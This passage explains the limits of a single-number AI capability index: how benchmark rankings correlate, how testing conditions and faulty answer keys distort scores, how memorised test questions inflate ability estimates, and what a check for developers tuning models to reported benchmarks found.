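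### Where a single scale misleads

The index reduces ability to one number, which is a reasonable approximation. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 between pairs from different categories. But models have particular strengths. GPT-6 Astra leads on mathematics but not on software engineering. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. A different mix of benchmarks could therefore reorder the leading models, and a rising index doesn't guarantee that models are getting better at inference. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that comparisons with people are harder still, because some tests are trivial for people and hard for models. Its alternative index scores each model on four abilities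 instead of one.

Changes in testing conditions can also look like changes in ability. Ho and colleagues took many of their scores from outside sources, which used different prompts, tools and amounts of computation, and kept the highest when a model had several scores on one benchmark. Faulty answer keys cause a different error, because the formula assumes that a good enough model can score 100%. On the original Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath, a perfect model would have scored about 57%. The formula would have rated the test as very hard and the model's ability as only slightly above the test's difficulty.

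Contamination is the most serious problem for separating better models from changed tests, because a memorised answer raises the score just as a worked-out one does. It can also distort the results of models that never saw the leaked questions. In the earlier example, suppose the new model had memorised part of the old test and scored 95% on it instead of 88%. Its estimated ability would be 2.9 instead of 2. Since it scored 50% on the harder test, the estimated difficulty of that test would also rise to 2.9, and so would the estimated ability of every other model that scored 50% on it. The error is smaller when many models have taken both tests, unless most of them have seen the same questions.

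Ho and colleagues looked for signs that developers were tuning their models to particular benchmarks by comparing benchmarks from 2024 or later that major developers had publicly reported with ones that none had. Models' estimated ability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or about a fifth of a year's progress, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is some evidence against widespread tuning to the newest tests. The comparison doesn't cover the older SuperGLUE, HellaSwag or Adversarial NLI, and it would miss any tuning or leakage that raised scores equally on both groups. Epoch AI warns that the index may overestimate some models for this reason, particularly those whose weights are public.
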